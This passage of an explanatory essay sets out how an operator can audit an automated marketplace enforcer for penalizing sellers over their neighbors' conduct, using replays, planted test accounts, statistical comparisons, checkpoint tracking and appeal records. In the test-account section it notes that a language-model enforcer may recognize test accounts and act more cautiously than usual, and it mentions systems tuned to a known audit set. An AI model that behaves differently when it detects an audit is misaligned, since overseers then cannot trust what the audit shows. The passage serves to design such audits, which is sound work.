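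Subtracting harm from the reward is useful even when the objective also has a threshold. If the reward counted only violations, training would keep favoring any harmful action that the threshold did not cover, such as pushing all ten sellers down the search results. Subtracting harm makes training favor such actions less, provided that every kind of harm is counted.

The operator will also have to pay for investigators and, at least at first, accept more fake reviews than a harsher enforcer would allow. Managers should allow for this when they set targets for the staff who run the system. If they still judge the staff only by the weekly number of fake reviews, the easiest way for them to meet the target will be to lower the threshold.

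## Auditing an enforcer for collective punishment

Because managers can quietly loosen an enforcer's limits, an operator has to check what it does in practice. The auditor's main task is to find out whether people's penalties change with other people's conduct while the evidence about them stays the same. A full audit has seven steps:

1. The operator and the auditor agree on thresholds for action before anyone sees a result.
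2. The operator hands over records of penalties, evidence, group links, appeals and model versions.
3. The auditor replays past decisions with only another person's conduct changed.
4. The auditor places test accounts that never break a rule in groups with and without a violator.
5. The auditor compares penalties on real sellers with clean records in groups where the enforcer has and has not flagged somebody.
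6. The auditor repeats the measurements on versions of the enforcer saved during training.
7. Investigators look for violations in a random sample of reviews, whether or not anybody reported them.

Replays are the cheapest of these tests. Test accounts give the most reliable evidence, because the auditor knows that they are innocent.

### Records to keep

| Record | What it should contain |
|---|---|
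| Penalties | Every measure that costs a seller something, including lower search placement and delayed payouts, with start and end dates |
| Evidence | All the enforcer's inputs at the moment of each decision |
| Group links | Shared addresses, devices and bank accounts, with the dates when each link began and ended |
| Appeals | Who could appeal, who did, the outcome and the reason for it, matched to the original penalty |
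| Model versions | The program, its settings or instructions, the code that calculates its inputs, and the state of its random number generator |

To calculate what share of innocent neighbors lost their accounts, the auditor needs records that include sellers whom the enforcer left alone. This means storing more data about honest people, so the operator should delete it after a fixed period.

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, explains that an auditor who uses appeals data must match each reversal to the batch of decisions it belongs to, not to the month it arrived. The auditor must also separate successful appeals from accounts that the company restored in bulk for other reasons. Otherwise, the audit can produce false findings.

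### Replaying decisions with a neighbor's conduct changed

Suppose the enforcer suspended the lamp seller after her neighbor posted thirty fake reviews. The auditor first reruns the same version of the enforcer on its original inputs to see whether it suspends her again. The auditor then deletes the neighbor's reviews, recalculates every input that depended on them, such as the violation count for the address, leaves the lamp seller's own record unchanged, and runs the enforcer again. If it no longer suspends her, the suspension depended on her neighbor's reviews.

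If the enforcer acts partly at random, the auditor needs many runs of both versions. If it suspends her in 90 of 100 runs with the neighbor's reviews and in 2 of 100 without them, the neighbor's conduct raised her risk by 88 percentage points. Averaging this difference over all the clean sellers in a sample gives D, the measure proposed earlier for a training experiment. *Fairness in Graph Mining* (2022), a survey, describes a simpler score for programs that always respond the same way, the percentage of people in a network whose result changes when only their sensitive attribute changes.

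Ma, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Fair Node Representations with Graph Counterfactual Fairness*, extended this idea to neighbors. They give the example of a bank whose loan decisions depend on the race of an applicant's close contacts. They also criticize earlier methods for changing one attribute and leaving everything else unchanged, since race can influence where people live and whom they know. An auditor can make a similar mistake by deleting the neighbor's reviews but overlooking a risk score that a separate program calculated from them. The lamp seller would then stay suspended in the replay, and the enforcer would pass the audit. Ma and colleagues had to train a model to estimate what else would have changed, but an operator can usually find out by rerunning its own code.

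Reading the logs takes less work than running replays, but it gives much weaker evidence. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) gives an example from a safety benchmark for AI agents. About 84.9% of successful attacks reached the agents through replies from online services, but 84.6% of the labeled tasks used that route, so the first figure is not evidence of a particular weakness. Similarly, most wrongly suspended sellers might share an address with an offender only because most sellers on the site do.

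Pakhomov and Nijkamp also found that a replay can go wrong without any obvious sign. They saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools failed at random, restored each one several times, and let a fixed program continue. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the position of the random number generator, and once the researchers restored that too, all 24 matched the original. An auditor should therefore compare unedited replays with the original decision, not only with each other.

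Exact replay may be impossible if the enforcer is a language model hosted by another company, because such models can give different answers to the same input. The auditor then has to compare averages over many runs. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) takes this approach to failures of AI agents, rerunning one step many times and measuring how the range of outcomes shifts. So far it has been validated only on artificial examples with a known cause.

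Some suspensions that disappear in a replay are ordinary mistakes. If an error in a device log made the lamp seller appear to have written her neighbor's reviews, deleting the reviews also removes the evidence against her. The auditor should count such cases separately and base the main result on sellers with no individual evidence against them.

An account's earlier penalties can hide a group penalty. *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, warns that automated systems can record violations so quickly that they accumulate and disable an account. If the lamp seller received two earlier strikes because of her neighbor, they look like her own violations. The auditor also has to replay those decisions and remove any strike that depended on somebody else's conduct.

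Replays can also miss groups that the auditor has not thought of. An enforcer might link sellers who use the same supplier or similar product photos. To search for such links, the auditor can delete every other seller's violations at once. If the lamp seller's suspension disappears, the auditor restores half of the violators' records, continues with whichever half brings the suspension back, and repeats. Ten rounds narrow about 1,000 violators to one, unless the penalty depends on several of them together.

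An operator can run replays before penalties take effect. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a system that can either check a whole period's decisions in one batch or check each rejection before it becomes final and send suspicious ones to a person. The system needs two queries per decision, which would be little extra work for a marketplace to catch a group suspension before anyone loses income.

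### Test accounts beside a violator

The auditor runs the test accounts and so knows which are innocent, whereas nobody may know that for certain in the real cases used for replays. Each clean account sells ordinary goods and never posts a fake review. At half of the addresses, chosen at random, another test account posts fake reviews of the auditor's own products, so the reviews mislead no real buyers. After four weeks, the auditor compares how many clean accounts the enforcer has penalized at addresses with and without a fake reviewer.

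Suppose the enforcer wrongly penalizes 1% of clean accounts at addresses without a violator, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a rate of 4% beside one. The number of clean accounts needed in each arm of the test is

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and m is their average. The number 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With p₁ = 0.04, p₂ = 0.01 and m = 0.025, the square brackets contain 0.433 + 0.185 = 0.618, so

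n = 0.618² / 0.03² ≈ 424.

The auditor would expect about 17 wrongful penalties among 424 accounts beside a violator and about four among 424 accounts that are not. Detecting a smaller difference would require far more accounts.

| Wrongful penalties without a violator | Wrongful penalties beside a violator | Clean accounts in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,319 |
| 1% | 4% | 424 |
| 1% | 10% | 100 |

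An audit with 100 accounts in each arm would usually miss a rate of 4%, so passing it would be weak evidence that the enforcer doesn't punish whole groups. With 424 accounts in each arm, the auditor would still miss a difference of this size one time in five. Running the whole test twice lowers the chance of missing it both times to 4%.

The calculation assumes one clean account per address. Accounts at the same address are likely to lose their shops together, so each extra account there adds less information. With five accounts per address and a correlation of 0.5 between their penalties, the auditor needs three times as many accounts, or 1,272 in each arm.

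Bhadra and Schweinberger (2025), in *Causal Inference Under Network Interference*, review a way to check such a result without a model of how the enforcer works. A computer randomly reassigns the violators among the addresses thousands of times and counts how often the reshuffled data have a gap as large as the real one. A gap of 17 penalties to four appears in fewer than one reshuffle in 100. In their simulations, one such test worked well when people's treatment affected others directly. It worked less well when the effect passed through other people's outcomes, and raising the number of people from 100 to 500 did not help. On the marketplace, a violation might get a business partner suspended, and that suspension might then count against the clean account. The auditor would have to look beyond direct neighbors to find such chains.

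AI agents could run this many accounts cheaply. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) gave such agents personas and measured how the content a platform promoted to them varied with the persona's location, age or gender. A marketplace auditor would instead vary only the neighbor's conduct. But hundreds of shops run by the same software may behave so similarly that the enforcer wrongly flags them as a fraud ring. This would raise the penalty rate in both arms and make a difference between them harder to detect.

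The test can also harm real people, because an enforcer that punishes groups will suspend the real sellers who share an address with a planted violator. The auditor should use addresses with only test accounts, or arrange for the operator to reverse any resulting penalties immediately.

A language-model enforcer may recognize test accounts, because new shops with thin histories and stilted product descriptions look artificial. It may then act more cautiously than usual. To reduce this risk, the auditor can copy the histories of real sellers and open the accounts over several months. The auditor can then check whether a second language model can tell the test accounts from real ones. If it does much better than chance, finding no group penalty in the test is weak evidence that the enforcer doesn't punish groups. A group penalty that appears in replays of real cases but not in the test accounts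 is another warning sign. Agarwal and colleagues describe a related problem, in which developers have tuned a system on a known audit set. Keeping some cases secret and replacing them regularly reduces that problem but doesn't eliminate it.

### Comparing real sellers

The operator's records cover the whole site, including kinds of group that the auditor's test accounts leave out. The auditor can use the records to compare sellers who have no confirmed violation but share a group with a flagged seller to similar sellers in groups with no flagged seller.

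A higher penalty rate among offenders' contacts does not prove collective punishment, because offenders often associate with each other. Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, tested more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles for hidden limits on their visibility. Such limits affected 2.3% of users in a random sample, 9.3% of users with a banned contact, and 45% of one cluster of 703 accounts. These figures make Twitter's suggestion that the limits were random bugs very unlikely. But the data are compatible both with Twitter penalizing people for their contacts and with people who broke the same rules talking to one another.

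An enforcer that ignores neighbors can still produce a large gap that looks like collective punishment. Suppose 2% of apparently clean sellers in unflagged groups secretly post fake reviews, as do 4% in flagged groups. If the enforcer suspends 80% of secret offenders and 1% of honest sellers in both kinds of group, it will suspend 2.6% of apparently clean sellers in unflagged groups and 4.2% in flagged ones.

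Shalizi and Thomas (2010) show in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that statistics alone generally cannot solve this problem. If two friends jump off a bridge one after the other, the first may have inspired the second, or they may have become friends because both like thrills. When unobserved traits influence both friendships and behavior, observational data cannot separate these explanations without strong assumptions. The auditor therefore needs more information, which investigators could gather by examining a random sample of apparently clean sellers in both kinds of group closely enough to find and exclude most of the secret offenders.

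An easier check is to compare sellers who stayed in the warehouse with those who left shortly before the fake reviews appeared, since the two groups are probably similar. If the enforcer suspends 4% of both groups, similarity is the likely explanation, but if it suspends only 2% of those who left, the current address probably matters. This is a negative control, a comparison in which the suspected cause should have no effect. The check fails if the enforcer still links former tenants to the address. *Identification and estimation of causal peer effects using instrumental variables* (2025) notes that an early study of pairs of people used a negative control to detect bias from similarity, but gave no formal way to account for it fully.

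An auditor can also compare suspension rates before and after the enforcer flags somebody in a group. Suppose the monthly rate for clean sellers rises from 3.0% to 6.5% after a flag in their group, while the rate in other groups rises from 2.0% to 2.5%. Lasting differences between the groups cannot explain the extra rise of 3 percentage points. But a broker of fake reviews might have visited the warehouse that month and recruited several sellers, which could also explain the rise.

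*Difference-in-Differences using Double Negative Controls and Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Fu and Wang, 2026) combines this before-and-after comparison with negative controls to allow for such hidden influences. On the marketplace, one control could be the penalties that a payment company imposes on the same sellers without seeing the marketplace's flags. If those penalties also rise, the sellers' own conduct has probably changed. Zhang and colleagues tested their method in simulations and applied it to a Chinese policy on green lending, so nobody yet knows how well it would work for penalties. An auditor should mainly use real-data comparisons to find suspicious groups, and then replay the individual cases.

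### Repeating the measurements during training

An enforcer might punish groups because it learned from past human decisions that did, or because later training rewarded it for doing so. To tell a constant flaw from drift, the developer saves a copy of the enforcer at regular points, called checkpoints, and the auditor replays the same cases with each copy. The results might look like this:

| Training completed | D with a constant flaw (percentage points) | D with drift (percentage points) |
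|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 0 |
| 25% | 6 | 1 |
| 50% | 7 | 4 |
| 100% | 6 | 9 |

If the flaw is constant, the developer should look at the data and inputs the enforcer started with. If the enforcer has drifted, the developer can go back to an early checkpoint, but further training on the same objective would probably cause the problem again. The auditor should record the share of clean sellers under suspension along with D, as in the training experiment.

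After deployment, D can change because the enforcer has changed or because the cases have. The auditor can tell these causes apart by running both the old and new versions of the enforcer on both old and new cases. If January's version has a D of 1 on both January's and June's cases, and June's version has a D of 5 on both, the enforcer has changed. If both versions have a D of 1 on January's cases and 5 on June's, the cases have changed, perhaps because more sellers now share an address.

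Agarwal and colleagues warn against comparing a current result with an old estimate's margin of error, because a test for drift has to allow for uncertainty in both periods. Frequent checks also produce false alarms. They calculate that if each check has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent checks have a 39.7% chance of at least one. Requiring a rise at two checkpoints in a row would prevent many of these. Developers can also be misled if they repeatedly choose the checkpoint with the lowest D, since that version may have done well on those cases by chance. The auditor should confirm the choice with cases that the developers have never seen.

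### Counting violations that nobody reports

A fall in recorded violations may be only concealment, so investigators should examine randomly chosen reviews without knowing which addresses the enforcer has penalized.

Suppose recorded violations fall by half after a penalty. Investigators found 100 fakes among 2,000 randomly chosen reviews before the penalty and 96 among another 2,000 afterwards. If fake reviews had halved, the second sample should have contained about 50, and chance is very unlikely to explain so large a difference. Most of the recorded improvement is therefore probably due to concealment.

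Investigators can miss well-disguised fake reviews. The auditor can measure how often this happens by mixing in reviews already known to be fake. If investigators catch 70% of these, the 100 other fakes they found suggest a true number of about 143. The auditor should repeat this check in every audit, because sellers under threat may learn to disguise their reviews better.

Reports remain useful as a minimum count of misses. Agarwal and colleagues point out that every confirmed report of a violation the system missed proves at least one miss, however few people report. They add that a fall in confirmed reports is never an improvement in itself.

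### What appeals can show

Successful appeals similarly give a minimum number of wrongful penalties. In an example by Agarwal and colleagues, a platform promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong, then reverses 47,000 out of a million on appeal. If all those reversals corrected mistakes, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, even if the people who appealed were unrepresentative. If the platform granted some appeals out of goodwill, it still missed its target unless those made up more than 36% of the reversals.

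A low number of reversals does not show that the enforcer is accurate. If users could appeal only 2% of removals, reversals could never exceed a limit of 3% of removals. Agarwal and colleagues would call such a result uninformative rather than clean, and they want platforms to decide in advance when to use that label.

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed in the act's first two years. But Grimm counted about 500 million moderation decisions a month in the second half of 2025, so users probably appeal only a small percentage. In the first half of 2025, outside dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed about content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. This suggests that platforms' own reviewers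 let many mistakes stand, though people may take only their strongest cases to an outside body.

Grimm's experience shows why an auditor should be careful with appeal records. Twitter locked his account over a post in 2021 and rejected his first appeal. After waiting three weeks for an answer to a second, he gave up and, with a single click, withdrew it, deleted the post and acknowledged breaking the rules. His post was extreme, and he says he remains ambivalent about it, but an innocent seller eager to reopen a shop could leave the same record of a withdrawn appeal and a confession.

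Appeals are least useful when the reviewers approve of group penalties. Reviewers who think it proper to suspend everyone at an address will reject the lamp seller's appeal, so the number of reversals will stay low. Agarwal and colleagues warn that an enforcer, its appeal reviewers and its auditors may all misread a rule in the same way. Some reviewers should therefore come from outside the company and apply the counterfactual test instead of the marketplace's rules. The Oversight Board also recommends giving outside researchers access to data about automated moderation.

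### How much blame each person deserves

If several people contributed to a violation, the auditor also has to judge whether each penalty fits that person's part in it. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives the example of two self-driving cars that approach a junction in snow. Neither brakes, and they crash. If both had braked, the first would have failed to stop with a probability of 0.2 and the second with a probability of 0.6, so there was a 0.12 probability that they would have crashed anyway. Mu and Najib divide responsibility for the other 0.88 with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages how much each participant adds over every order in which they could join. The first car gets 0.64 and the second 0.24, because the first had a better chance of stopping.

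For the thirty fake reviews in the warehouse, the neighbor's share would be 1, and the lamp seller's would be 0 because she had no way to prevent them. An auditor can use such shares to find penalties on people who contributed nothing to the violation.

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) sets out properties that a method for assigning blame should have. People who made no difference should get no blame, total blame should not exceed the loss, and uncertainty about who did what should never increase anybody's blame. Suspending all twelve sellers for one seller's reviews violates all three. The standard methods have flaws too, since the Shapley value can assign more blame to an agent that performs better, and the related Banzhaf index can assign more total blame than there was loss. These methods also need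 good information about what each participant did, so they are better suited to judging a penalty after an investigation than to finding a culprit.

Instructions can discourage a language model from blaming bystanders. *VerifyMAS* (2026) uses a model to identify which AI agent in a team caused a failure. The prompt tells the model not to name agents merely because they appear near the error, and allows it to name none. An operator could give a language-model enforcer similar instructions, but would still need replays and test accounts to check whether it follows them.

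### When to act on the results

The operator should publish its thresholds before the audit. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the Digital Services Act makes platforms report how accurate their automated moderation was, but does not make them commit to a target, so there is nothing for a platform to miss. For the marketplace, reasonable thresholds would be:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| A replay or an appeal shows that one seller lost an account because of somebody else's conduct | Redress for that seller |
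| D is above 1 percentage point at two checks in a row | Correction within 30 days, with a person reviewing every new suspension in the affected kind of group |
| Recorded violations fall, but the random sample shows no comparable fall | Correction of the violation count used in training, and no credit to the penalty for the fall |
| The enforcer penalizes clean test accounts more often beside a violator, and chance is an unlikely explanation | The operator switches off automated suspensions |
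| More than 5% of suspensions prove wrongful | The operator switches off automated suspensions |
| The operator cannot reproduce past decisions or supply the records | No permanent closures until it can |

These figures are judgments, and an operator with harsher penalties should choose lower ones. Even a D of 1 percentage point means about 500 extra suspensions of clean sellers if 50,000 of them share an address with a violator during a year.

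Redress should include people who never appealed. The operator should replay every suspension since the last version of the enforcer that passed the audit, changing only other people's conduct, and reopen each account that is no longer suspended in the replay. It should also erase the resulting strikes, restore the seller's search placement and pay for lost sales. Replaying cases one by one takes longer than compensating everyone in a broad category, but it reduces the risk of paying thousands of people who were not victims, as the Dutch government reportedly did.
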